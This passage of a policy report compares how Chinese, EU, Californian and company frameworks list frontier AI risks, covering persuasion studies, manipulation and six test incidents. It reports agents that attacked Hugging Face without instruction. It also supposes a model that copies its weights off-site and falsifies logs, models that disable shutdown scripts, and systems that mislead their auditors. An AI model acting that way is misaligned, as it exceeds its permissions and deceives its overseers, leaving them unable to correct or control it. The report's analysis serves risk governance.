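China's binding rules still cover little of the standard list. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, includes an article on AI for the first time. Zhang Linghan explains in 环球网 that the article supports research and calls for ethical norms, risk monitoring and new forms of safety oversight. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that it creates no new duties for AI developers and doesn't directly address the use of AI for cyberattacks.

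Version 2.0 of TC260's framework warned that users could become emotionally dependent on human-like AI products, which it treats as a derivative risk. The EU code doesn't include this among its specified risks. China's national rules on human-like AI services, which address the risk, took effect in July 2026, within ten months of the warning. Terrorists' use of AI to learn about weapons was then still covered only by guidance.

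Mandatory rules may cover loss of control next. In July 2026 the national standards administration approved the drafting of a mandatory standard on the basic safety of AI agents, according to *网信产业动态周报*, which calls it the first of its kind in the world. The same month, the state planning agency promised to speed up work on an AI Law, and repeated the promise in November. Scholars have circulated drafts, but China has not passed such a law.

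### Has China adopted the list?

The case that China has come to share the list is stronger than when the Carnegie Endowment (2024) wrote that "major open questions" remained about what China's concern with AI safety covered. TC260 has since used an American description of weapons and cyber risks, made preventing loss of control a principle, and described deceptive models in much the same terms as Western researchers do. Sheehan and Singer report that Hong considers the attention to extreme risks one of the most important changes in version 2.0.

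Political statements have gone further. Concordia AI's newsletter reported in September 2026 that the AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the biological risks of AI. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Officials read essays in party journals as a guide to what the leadership considers acceptable to say, though the essays don't bind developers.

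The other reading is that China has placed a few shared dangers in a framework with different priorities. Sheehan and Singer count nearly 30 risks in version 2.0. They point out that control of politically sensitive content has driven most of China's binding AI rules, and they expect that to continue. Some of the agreement Chinese experts describe is also about subjects other than the shared dangers. When Hong told China Daily that version 2.0 follows international practice, the main example was the labelling of AI-generated content.

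Other official documents also cover only some of the risks. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 mentions AI in connection with dual-use chemicals but does not mention other AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The same issue reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The ranking predates the break-ins of summer 2026, so the think tank might rank the risk higher today.

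The second reading fits the frameworks better. China has adopted some of the entries, in places almost word for word, but it hasn't given them the status they have in the EU code or California's law, where listed risks trigger specific duties. A binding rule would change this assessment. If the mandatory standard for agents requires developers to test whether a model will disable its own shutdown script, part of the loss-of-control entry will have legal force in China, whatever heading TC260 puts it under.

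## Why manipulation is on some lists and not on others

Signatories of the EU code must always assess harmful manipulation, but the definition of catastrophic risk that California, New York and Illinois share leaves it out. AI companies are divided too. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its main safety framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own five months later.

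There are four plausible explanations for why some lists omit manipulation: the harm builds up slowly, it is hard to measure, American free-speech law protects persuasion, and other laws may already deal with the problem. None of them fits every list.

### Opposite decisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, rated persuasion on a scale from "low" to "critical". The company's recent models had reached "medium" by the time it stopped rating persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

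OpenAI said it made the change because persuasion didn't fit its criteria for severe harm and because many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It said it would deal with persuasion in other ways. It bans the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, investigates influence operations, and supports state laws on content provenance, or records of where an image or video came from.

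In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that persuasion wasn't even among the research categories, where OpenAI puts dangers that don't yet meet its criteria. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more neutral, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

OpenAI brought the risk back in a narrower form in May 2026, in the Frontier Governance Framework it wrote to comply with the law. The EU code covers distortion of "behaviour or beliefs" and includes attempts to manipulate a few important decision-makers. OpenAI's general wording mentions only behaviour, and its examples are all campaigns aimed at public opinion or democratic processes.

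OpenAI also argues that monitoring a model after release may work better against these risks than testing it beforehand. The EU code still requires tests and tiers, and these may be in the full version that goes to the AI Office.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Both events behind the rewrite concerned cyberattacks, so there is no particular reason to expect persuasion to return to the framework.

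Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation in September 2025, crediting work with experts in industry, academia and government and lessons from earlier versions of its framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). The EU code, which Google had signed, had come out two months earlier and used the same term. The code may well have prompted the addition, though the timing and the shared term are only circumstantial evidence.

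In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google calls this level exploratory and decides for itself whether a model has reached it. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the whole framework for relying on internal judgement.

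Google agrees with OpenAI that manipulation differs from a weapons attack. It writes that the harm would come more slowly and that society could defend itself. But Google treats this as a reason to avoid very costly security measures, while OpenAI left the whole category out.

### What the persuasion experiments found

Most persuasion experiments follow the same steps. People rate how much they agree with a statement, read a message or talk to a chatbot, then rate the statement again. Researchers compare the change with the change in a control group. Bengio and colleagues collected a representative sample of studies, including these:

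| What the AI tried to do | Participants | Effect of AI | Effect of humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade with political propaganda | 8,221 | 21.2 points | 23 points |
| Persuade with written messages on policy | 25,982 | 9 points | 8 points |
| Change answers to trivia questions | 1,242 | 17 points | 9 points |
| Weaken belief in conspiracy theories | 2,190 | 16.5 points | Not tested |
| Influence people's writing through suggestions | 1,506 | 13 points | Not tested |
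| Cause errors in work with long documents | 108 | Error rate up 40 points | Not tested |

The studies measured effects in different ways, so the rows aren't directly comparable. The effect in the last row is small, but it may matter most for AI safety because that study measured mistakes in a realistic task instead of opinions. In the conspiracy study, the effect lasted at least two months. Many people would call that result beneficial, but it took the same skill that a propagandist would want.

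The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In it, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale.

Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

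The researchers also tested what makes a model persuasive:

- **Size:** training a model with ten times as much computation added about 1.6 points.
- **Later training:** two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.
- **Personal information:** telling the model about the person added less than half a point on average.
- **Facts:** telling the model to provide information produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was only told to be persuasive.

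In one test, researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and always sent that reply. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o, a far larger model.

These results fit poorly with the EU code's definition, which lists personalised targeting as one of the main methods of manipulation. Bengio and colleagues note that some other studies found a larger effect from personalisation, about 3 points, so the question is still open.

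The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The models filled their replies with claims, and more of those claims were false. A test that measures only how far opinions moved would not distinguish a model that persuaded people honestly from one that misled them.

### AI against expert persuaders

In 2025, most studies compared AI's persuasiveness with that of ordinary people or written text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) set a much harder test, with human persuaders who included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

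| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

For the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved slightly, but this could have been due to chance.

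Speed seems to explain the AI's advantage. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

AI also influenced behaviour, and was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for the charity Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which chatbots shifted voters' preferences and got people to sign petitions.

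All of these conversations were in writing, so a skilled human might do better face to face. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that models lack the skill. It also goes further than the cautious conclusion of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that AI matched experts at writing persuasive text.

Google DeepMind (2026) tries to test for manipulation specifically. It measures efficacy, meaning whether a model succeeds in changing people, and propensity, meaning how readily it uses manipulative methods. Researchers first record people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to a group without AI or to one of two groups that talk to a model. The researchers explicitly steer the model in only one of those two groups. Afterwards they measure attitudes and behaviour and explain the experiment to the participants.

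Measuring a model's propensity to manipulate improves on using opinion scores alone, because it can distinguish a model that argues well from one that deceives. It also helps when nobody asked the model to manipulate anyone.

### Influence campaigns outside the laboratory

Real campaigns have achieved much less than the experiments might suggest. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI companies that investigated influence operations using their models found little evidence that people widely shared the content. Only about 1% of social media content flagged as misleading was AI-generated.

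One reason some lists leave out manipulation is that getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it. Researchers can pay someone to talk to a chatbot for nine minutes, but a campaign has to find people who are willing to do so. People outside an experiment also hear competing views and have more to lose by adopting a false belief.

This evidence is limited because it dates from before December 2025 and mostly concerns posts. Hackenburg and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that political campaigns and covert influence operations were reportedly using AI to hold conversations with the public. Since conversations are more persuasive than messages, the poor results of AI-written posts don't show that these newer campaigns will fail.

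A chatbot's effect on public opinion depends heavily on how many voters use it. As a rough calculation, suppose a conversation moves someone's opinion by 10 points and 40% of the effect, or 4 points, lasts a month. If a campaign persuades 1 in 100 voters to talk to its chatbot, average opinion across the electorate moves by 0.04 points. If half of all voters already use a chatbot and it pushes the same view, the average moves by 2 points. These points measure agreement rather than votes, but a 2-point shift could matter in a close election.

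Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so companies with popular chatbots have a reach that most propagandists lack. A developer that wanted to influence these people, or a government that could pressure the developer, would already have an audience. Google's framework lists manipulation under misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model's capabilities. That definition covers a foreign propagandist much more clearly than it covers Google itself.

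### Slow harm and thresholds for sudden disasters

The harm threshold in the state laws counts only casualties and property damage from a single incident. A campaign that slightly shifts the views of a million people causes neither, even if it changes who wins an election. OpenAI's criteria also exclude such a campaign, since they require a high death toll or enormous economic damage.

A threshold for severe harm doesn't have to be based only on deaths. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues included political disruption in their definition of extreme risk. The EU code lists manipulation among its four risks and sets no casualty figure for any of them. Google limits its framework mainly to severe harm but doesn't define severity by a number of deaths, so manipulation can qualify.

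Manipulation causes harm slowly, which is a good explanation for why the state laws and OpenAI's framework leave it out, but something else must have kept it out of the federal documents. The White House accord of September 2026 leaves it out even though it sets no casualty threshold. The November proposal for official hazard levels, which would classify models by what they can do, also leaves it out.

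### Measuring persuasion and recognising manipulation

The experiments show that researchers can measure persuasion well. In one respect it is easier to test than help with biological weapons, because researchers can study real persuasion with consenting adults, while tests involving weapons often have to use a harmless substitute. OpenAI was already rating its models for persuasion when it dropped the category, so a lack of tests can't have been the whole reason for dropping it.

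Cost may have been a factor. OpenAI wants automated tests it can run on each of its frequent new models, but a good persuasion study needs hundreds or thousands of people.

It is hard to say when persuasion becomes manipulation. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation, and that realistic studies raise ethical problems. For example, a researcher can't secretly deceive voters during an election to see whether the deception works.

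No one knows how many points of opinion change amount to severe harm. A 10-point shift on railway policy may do nothing, while a much smaller shift in a general's judgement could start a war. This is probably why Google calls its manipulation threshold exploratory and OpenAI has none.

Being hard to measure doesn't by itself keep a risk off the lists. Loss of control is at least as hard to measure as manipulation, and the EU code and all three state laws include it.

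### Free speech in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution strongly protects political speech, and governments can rarely restrict it based on its content. A law against manipulative AI would have to distinguish manipulation from ordinary campaigning, and opponents would probably challenge it in court.

Several American documents fit this explanation. For example, the Action Plan objects to misinformation guidance, and the November 2026 proposal limits federal examiners. California's definition does cover extortion and theft by false pretences, which can involve manipulating a victim, but both are already crimes. China, where the state controls political content, lists cognitive warfare in its framework.

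None of this proves that free-speech law was the reason, and the committee that analysed SB 53 didn't give one. A duty to test a model is also very different from a ban on what it may output. And lawmakers were willing to list the danger of models giving instructions for making a weapon, even though those instructions are words too.

Politics may have mattered as much as constitutional law. A regulator that decided which messages manipulate voters would anger whichever party it ruled against. Leaving manipulation out makes a bill easier to pass, particularly in Congress, where neither party's frontier AI bills have become law.

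Free-speech law can't explain OpenAI's decision, because the First Amendment limits governments, not companies. OpenAI already forbids political campaigning with its products, which probably goes further than an American government could.

### Other laws against manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. One could argue that this makes a separate entry in the code unnecessary.

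This doesn't explain the pattern, because it would give the EU the least reason to list manipulation and the United States the most, and the opposite happened. The ban and the code also apply at different times. A regulator can use the ban against a manipulative product, such as an app that tricks lonely people into spending their savings, while the code requires a developer to find out before releasing a model whether it could power such an app.

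OpenAI applies the same argument to its own rules, addressing manipulation through its usage policies and investigations instead of its main safety framework. That can work when people can reach a model only through OpenAI's services, but not when anyone can download the weights, because the developer then can't monitor how people use the model or close their accounts.

### The case for listing manipulation

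The best argument for listing manipulation is that the capability already exists and is cheap. A campaign that could once afford 50 canvassers can now use AI to talk with anyone who will reply, and each conversation may be more effective than one with a professional. An election is also hard to rerun if evidence of manipulation emerges a year later.

Manipulation could also make other risks on the list worse. A model that evades human control may first need to mislead the people who test it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could influence its auditors. The experiment in which AI increased errors by 40 points suggests that this is plausible, though it involved only 108 people.

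Other protections look weak. Google counts on social defences, but labelling content as AI-generated hasn't reduced manipulation in studies, which also undermines OpenAI's reliance on content provenance. Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence that education helps, and people who know a lot about AI or use it often are just as easy to deceive.

### The case against listing it

The best objection to listing manipulation is that it isn't specific to frontier models. If a small model that runs on a laptop can match a much larger one after some extra training, rules for the largest developers won't stop a determined propagandist. AI's advantage over expert debaters came from writing long replies quickly, which small models can also do. The EU's drafters probably removed discrimination from their list because simpler software can also discriminate, and it is fair to ask why they didn't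 apply the same reasoning to manipulation.

Restrictions could also block useful work. Teachers, doctors and charities all try to change what people believe or do. A safeguard that stops a model from changing voters' opinions might also stop it from persuading a patient to give up a dangerous belief. A company that decides which political arguments count as manipulation also gains political influence.

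Finally, critics of listing manipulation can point to the poor results of real campaigns. Nobody has shown that AI persuasion decided an election, but there is already strong evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks.

The current evidence supports requiring developers to assess and monitor manipulation, but not yet a rule that blocks a model above a certain persuasion score. Models do have the ability to manipulate people, so developers should have to check for it. But nobody can say how much harm to expect from a model with a given score, and a developer can often reduce the danger by monitoring how people use the model.

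### What evidence would settle it

Field studies would help most. Researchers could work with real campaigns to compare voters who were offered an AI conversation with similar voters who weren't, while opponents campaigned as usual. If the effect on turnout or votes disappeared, the case for a special category for manipulation would be much weaker. If the effect lasted until election day, drafters would find it hard to justify leaving manipulation out.

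To test the objection about small models, researchers could also train cheap open models for persuasion and compare them with the newest frontier models under the same conditions. If the cheap models did equally well, manipulation would belong in laws that cover campaigns, platforms and AI products of every size. If the frontier models did much better, that would support keeping manipulation in the rules for their developers.

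Researchers would need experiments to find out whether a model could manipulate an important decision-maker, because opinion surveys can't settle the question. People such as auditors or military officers would make realistic decisions with help from a model that was secretly trying to mislead them. If trained professionals had time to check the model's claims and still made the wrong choice, manipulation would belong even on lists that cover only sudden disasters.

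## The same incidents tested against each definition

The lists disagree most visibly about manipulation, but the documents also define the risks they share in different ways. Applying the EU code, California's SB 53, China's Framework 2.0 and the 2026 International AI Safety Report to the same six incidents shows how much the definitions differ.

We assume each incident involves a frontier model from a large developer that has signed the EU code. For each one, we ask whether the developer had to consider this kind of incident beforehand and whether it must tell a regulator afterwards. Of the four documents, only the EU code and SB 53 create such duties. New York and Illinois copied California's definition, so the results for SB 53 mostly apply there too.

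### A novice with a toxin

A man with no laboratory training makes a toxin with expert-level help from a model and injures 60 people, all of them seriously.

Under the EU code, this is a CBRN attack that the model enabled, a risk the developer should have assessed before release. After the attack, the developer has 15 days from learning of its model's involvement to report to the AI Office, or 10 days if anyone dies, according to Zacherl's copy of the code. It must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

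SB 53 covers the attack under expert-level assistance with a chemical or biological weapon. The developer has 15 days to tell the state, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the man is still at large with more of the toxin. But the statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), doesn't define "serious injury". If a court decided that only 45 of the victims were seriously injured, the developer would have nothing to report under SB 53, while the EU would require a report even if only one were.

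Lawyers could also disagree about the word "foreseeable". A developer whose tests had found no danger could argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack, so no "catastrophic risk" had come about. That reading would excuse developers from reporting the disasters they were least prepared for, and a court would probably resist it.

China's framework also covers the case. The passage Jiang quotes is about "extremists or terrorists" who learn to make such weapons. A lone poisoner with a private grudge may be neither, but the dangerous knowledge is the same. The international report would class the attack under biological and chemical risks.

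### A criminal who attacks hospitals

A criminal uses a model to break into hospital networks, chooses the targets, and tells the model when to lock the patient records.

An attack on dozens of hospitals would probably be large-scale and sophisticated enough to fall under the EU code's cyber entry, while one on a single clinic with outdated software might not. In either case, the developer had to assess beforehand whether its model could enable a large attack. The developer has two days to report a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. If the hospitals restore their records from backups within a week, the disruption is arguably reversible, and the five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach applies instead.

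SB 53 doesn't cover the attack, because a human directed it. The dispute would be over how much direction counts as "meaningful". A criminal who approves every step clearly gives enough, but one who picks a target and comes back three days later for the ransom may not. A lawyer could also argue that the model evaded its developer's control if the criminal had bypassed its safeguards, but that argument is weaker because the model was doing what its user wanted.

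Version 1.0 of China's framework lists cyberattacks, and SESEC notes that version 2.0 keeps the same structure and adds detail. If the criminal had retrained an open model for the attack, it would also match the warning about "malicious models" that Sheehan and Singer quote. In September 2025, TC260 issued guidelines on responding to AI emergencies. According to Concordia AI, the guidelines treat an AI service's sharing of hacking techniques as a content security incident, the same category they use for other harmful or illegal information. The international report also has an entry for cyberattacks.

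### Agents that break in on their own

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a cybersecurity test, though nobody had told them to. The attack caused no deaths.

Two of the EU code's entries, cyber and loss of control, could apply. The agents carried out a cyberattack, but the cyber entry covers risks from "enabling" attacks, which more naturally describes helping someone else. Loss of control may fit better, because that entry requires only that people lose the ability to "reliably direct" a model, even if they can still switch it off. A developer could reply that one failure in a test doesn't show that its staff had lost that ability.

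The code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach that their model led to. This duty covers a model's entire life, including development, so it applies even if the model was unreleased. A developer could more plausibly object that the code defers to the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. That definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law.

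On that reading, the five-day deadline would apply only to breaches that also caused one of those harms. But the code names cyberattacks without that condition, so the stronger reading is that signatories have to report them.

The agents' conduct is of a kind covered by SB 53's definition, because no human was meaningfully overseeing it, but the harm was far too small to meet the definition. The state might still learn about the break-in from the developer's confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

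The developer would have to file an incident report only if the model had deceived the developer. An agent that finds a way past a barrier has subverted a control, but it hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. The exemption for tests designed to elicit deception probably wouldn't apply, because this was a test of hacking skill. The victim could send in its own report, because California accepts reports from the public, but the state doesn't have to review it.

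Framework 2.0 fits this case poorly. Its cyber risks come from how people use AI, and it describes AI escaping control as a future risk. The entry in version 3.0 on agents that attack without instructions fits much better, and TC260 gave agents their own risk management appendix in that version. Under the international report's definition, the break-in would count as a reliability problem as long as people could still stop the agents.

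### A model that copies itself

A model copies its weights to a rented server outside its developer's control. The copy sits idle and damages nothing.

The EU code is clearest about loss of control in this incident, because nobody can reliably shut down the copy and the code's entry names self-replication as a possible cause. The code also gives "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" as an example of a breach that developers must report within five days, and its glossary includes transfers by the model itself. The objection based on the AI Act's definition applies here too. If the developer had already published the weights, there would be no secure storage to copy them out of.

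Under SB 53, the reporting duty again depends on deception, because the idle copy hasn't hurt anyone. The developer may well have to report the transfer if the model falsified logs to hide it, but probably not if the model used a permission that an engineer had left open, even though the copy would be equally outside the developer's control.

The Chinese text closely matches this case. It warns of AI "autonomously acquiring external resources, self-replicating" and eventually competing with people for control, although an idle copy isn't yet competing for control. Geopolitechs lists kill switches among the framework's technical measures, but a switch on the developer's servers may not disable the copy.

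Under the international report's definition, an incident is a loss of control only if there is no clear way to regain control. If the server company can delete the copy when asked, the incident doesn't qualify.

### A campaign that swings a referendum

A campaign uses a model to hold a personalised conversation with each voter, and wins a close referendum.

The EU code's manipulation entry covers personalised targeting of large populations. Lawyers could disagree about whether the campaign amounts to "strategic distortion" if everything the model told voters was true. The developer would have a better defence if the chatbot told voters who was paying for it, because the entry emphasises hidden influence.

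The developer must assess this risk in advance but may never have to report that it happened, because changing the result of a vote isn't one of the outcomes with a reporting deadline. The 15-day deadline would apply if the campaign had also broken an EU law that protects fundamental rights, for example by misusing voters' personal data.

California's SB 53 has no clause that covers the campaign. China's framework covers it as cognitive warfare, most clearly if a foreign state ran it. Concordia AI gives large-scale AI misinformation as an example of the most serious of the four tiers in TC260's emergency guidelines, so a campaign based on lies could be a top-level incident in China. The international report covers the campaign under influence and manipulation.

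### A conventional bomb

A man plans a bombing with a model's help and kills 60 people. The bomb contains only ordinary explosives.

None of the EU code's four specified risks fits this incident. The developer itself could still have identified explosives as a systemic risk, because the code's list of dangerous capabilities includes "other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities". But "such" may not cover ordinary bombs. People could also find bomb-making instructions long before frontier models existed, so a developer could reasonably conclude that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models.

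The developer would still have to report the deaths within 10 days if its model "directly or indirectly" led to them. Designing the detonator would probably meet that test, but only looking up train times might not.

SB 53 doesn't apply, although the death toll exceeds its threshold, because the weapon was conventional and a human carried out the attack. If the man had packed the bomb with radioactive material and the model had given expert help with that, the law would apply even if the explosion killed the same 60 people.

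China's weapons entry doesn't include ordinary explosives, but version 1.0 has a broader entry on crime. The bombing is plainly malicious use, but it has no obvious place in the international report because none of the entries in that class covers explosives.

### The results

Only the toxin attack falls clearly within all four documents:

| Incident | EU code | SB 53 | China's Framework 2.0 | International AI Safety Report |
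|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin | Yes, CBRN | Yes, weapons | Yes, weapons knowledge | Yes, biological and chemical risks |
| Ransomware | Yes, if large-scale and sophisticated | No, a human directed it; arguable if direction was loose | Yes, cyberattacks | Yes, cyberattacks |
| Break-in by agents | Arguable, as loss of control or cyber offence | Conduct fits, but too little harm | Unclear; version 3.0 covers it | Yes, as a reliability problem |
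| Self-copying | Yes, loss of control | Conduct fits, but no harm | Yes, as a future risk | Only if there is no clear way to regain control |
| Referendum | Yes; arguable if the messages are true | No | Yes, cognitive warfare | Yes, influence and manipulation |
| Conventional bomb | Not a specified risk; the developer may add it | No | Yes, as crime | No clear entry |

The reporting duties differ even more:

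| Incident | Report due under the EU code | Report due under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxin | 15 days, or 10 if someone dies | 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent |
| Ransomware | 2 or 5 days | None |
| Break-in by agents | 5 days (arguable) | Only if the model deceived its developer |
| Self-copying | 5 days (arguable) | Only if the model deceived its developer |
| Referendum | 15 days, but only if it broke fundamental rights law | None |
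| Conventional bomb | 10 days | None |

### Helping a person or acting alone

SB 53's weapons provision covers a model that helps a human, but its provision on cyberattacks and other crimes covers only a model that acts without one. Neither provision covers the ransomware attack or the bombing. If an agent had planned the bombing by itself and flown the bomb to its target by drone, the 60 deaths would count, because the same act by a human would be murder.

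A defender of SB 53 could argue that the police can already arrest a human bomber, while nobody is clearly responsible when a model acts alone. Expert help with a nerve agent is also much harder to find than help with a pipe bomb, which could justify treating CBRN weapons differently. This defence is reasonable for the bomb but weaker for ransomware, because expert hacking skill is scarce too.

The EU code has a smaller gap in the other direction. Three of its four entries concern risks from "enabling" something, a word that fits a model helping people more than a model acting alone. The loss-of-control entry covers much of what the other three might miss.

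### Capability and actual harm

The EU code also covers "near misses", such as when an engineer notices a model copying itself and cuts the connection in time. The developer doesn't have to report a near miss immediately, but it may have to review its safety framework and update the risk report it gives the AI Office. If a serious incident follows, the developer's report on that incident must include any pattern of related near misses. SB 53 has no such category, so the state would normally hear about the model's attempt to copy itself only if it involved deception.

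Under the EU's approach, the AI Office could receive more reports than its staff can investigate, because a popular model may play some indirect part in many crimes. Developers may also miss incidents, because the deadlines start only when they learn that their model was involved. To prevent deliberate ignorance, the code requires developers to check sources such as police reports, news coverage and incident databases.

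### Closed and open lists

Under California's closed list, a developer doesn't have to assess referendums or ordinary bombs, however much harm they might do. The EU code's list is open, but a signatory might still leave out explosives for the reasons above.

After a bombing, though, the EU code would require the developer to consider the incident when it next compiled its list of possible risks. The developer could still decide that explosives weren't a systemic risk. In California, it could continue to leave ordinary explosives out of its assessments unless the legislature changed the definition.

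## How the list spread between jurisdictions

The definitions differ in detail, but they cover too many of the same subjects for the overlap to be a coincidence. Either drafters took the list from one another, or they reached similar lists separately because they faced the same evidence. The scientist Francis Galton raised a similar problem in the 1880s about customs that several societies share. Two societies with the same custom count as separate cases only if neither borrowed it from the other.

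In a 2008 study of anti-smoking rules in 675 American cities, the political scientists Charles Shipan and Craig Volden distinguished four ways policies spread: learning from earlier adopters, economic competition, imitation of larger cities, and coercion by state governments. The first two are the most useful for explaining how the list of AI risks spread. Experts apply what they learned working on one document to the next, and companies that sell the same model everywhere press for matching rules.

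### Experts who worked on several documents

Yoshua Bengio and Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, each worked on the International AI Safety Report, the EU code and the California report. The contributor lists in the 2026 international report, Zacherl's copy of the code and the California report by Bommasani and colleagues show how many roles overlap:

| Person | International report, 2026 | EU code | California report, 2025 |
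|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair | Chair, technical safeguards | Reviewer |
| Rishi Bommasani | Writing group | Vice-chair, transparency | Lead writer |
| Markus Anderljung | Informal reviewer | Vice-chair, governance | Reviewer |
| Scott Singer | Writing group | None | Lead writer |
| Anka Reuel | None | Vice-chair, governance | Writing and editing group |
| Daniel Privitera | Adviser to the chair | Vice-chair, technical safeguards | None |
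| Marietje Schaake | Senior adviser | Chair, governance | None |

Some of these roles are weaker evidence than they seem. Bommasani worked on the code's transparency chapter, which covers how developers document their models and has no list of risks, so his role doesn't connect California's list to the EU's. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, with Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl as vice-chairs, and none of the three appears among the contributors to the other two documents. But all nine chairs and vice-chairs signed a statement as the people responsible for the whole safety chapter, so Bengio's influence may have reached beyond the group he led.

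The code may also have influenced the international report. From February to July 2025, the last months of work on the code, Privitera advised Bengio on planning the report's 2026 edition. That edition narrowed its scope to frontier risks, much like the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The timing is consistent with influence from the code, but Bengio gives other reasons for the change.

Governments may also have picked these people because they already worried about frontier risks. The pool of candidates is small, and the EU chairs complained that the market for top experts willing to work in government is "extremely tight". If so, the overlap in authors partly resulted from the list's popularity as well as partly causing it.

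The evidence for this channel is strong in California, where SB 53 repeats examples that the California report took from the international report. The evidence for the EU code is circumstantial.

The same people are now helping to put the laws into effect. Singer led *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53. Its co-authors include Ziosi and Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the 2026 international report. Another co-author, Michael Chen, has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports. Ideas from the EU code could therefore affect how California applies its law, although only the legislature can change the definition of catastrophic risk.

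### One compliance process for several laws

Developers have reason to want matching lists because one set of tests costs less than several. In August 2025, while California's legislature was still amending SB 53, OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote to Governor Newsom, asking the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign the code.

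California agreed to much less than OpenAI proposed. SB 53 lets state officials accept an equivalent federal standard for reporting critical safety incidents if the standard is meant to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it doesn't let them accept the EU code as a substitute. If Newsom and the legislature had accepted OpenAI's proposal in full, a company could have complied in California by following the EU code, whose list of risks includes manipulation. California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves manipulation out.

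New York and Illinois have similar clauses. Illinois also requires any federal substitute to include audits at least as rigorous as its own, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out. These clauses give federal officials a reason to adopt the states' category, because a standard that ignored catastrophic risk wouldn't replace the state duties. Congress hasn't passed a standard that would replace them, so the list could spread this way, but there is no documented case of it.

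OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for both California's law and the EU code, so an American company now publishes a list that includes manipulation, even though no American law requires it. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this pattern the "Brussels effect", in which companies apply EU rules elsewhere because running two systems costs more than following the stricter one.

OpenAI published the framework on the day the Illinois House passed its bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The law firm advises other developers to build a single compliance programme for all three states. It says the laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the company is based.

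OpenAI now promotes this as a political strategy. Lehane (2026) calls it "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. Under this strategy, states align their laws first, the federal government builds a national standard on them, and an American-led global framework follows. In a separate blueprint, OpenAI asks the federal government to build on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. If Congress copied the definition in those laws, it would also copy their gap on manipulation.

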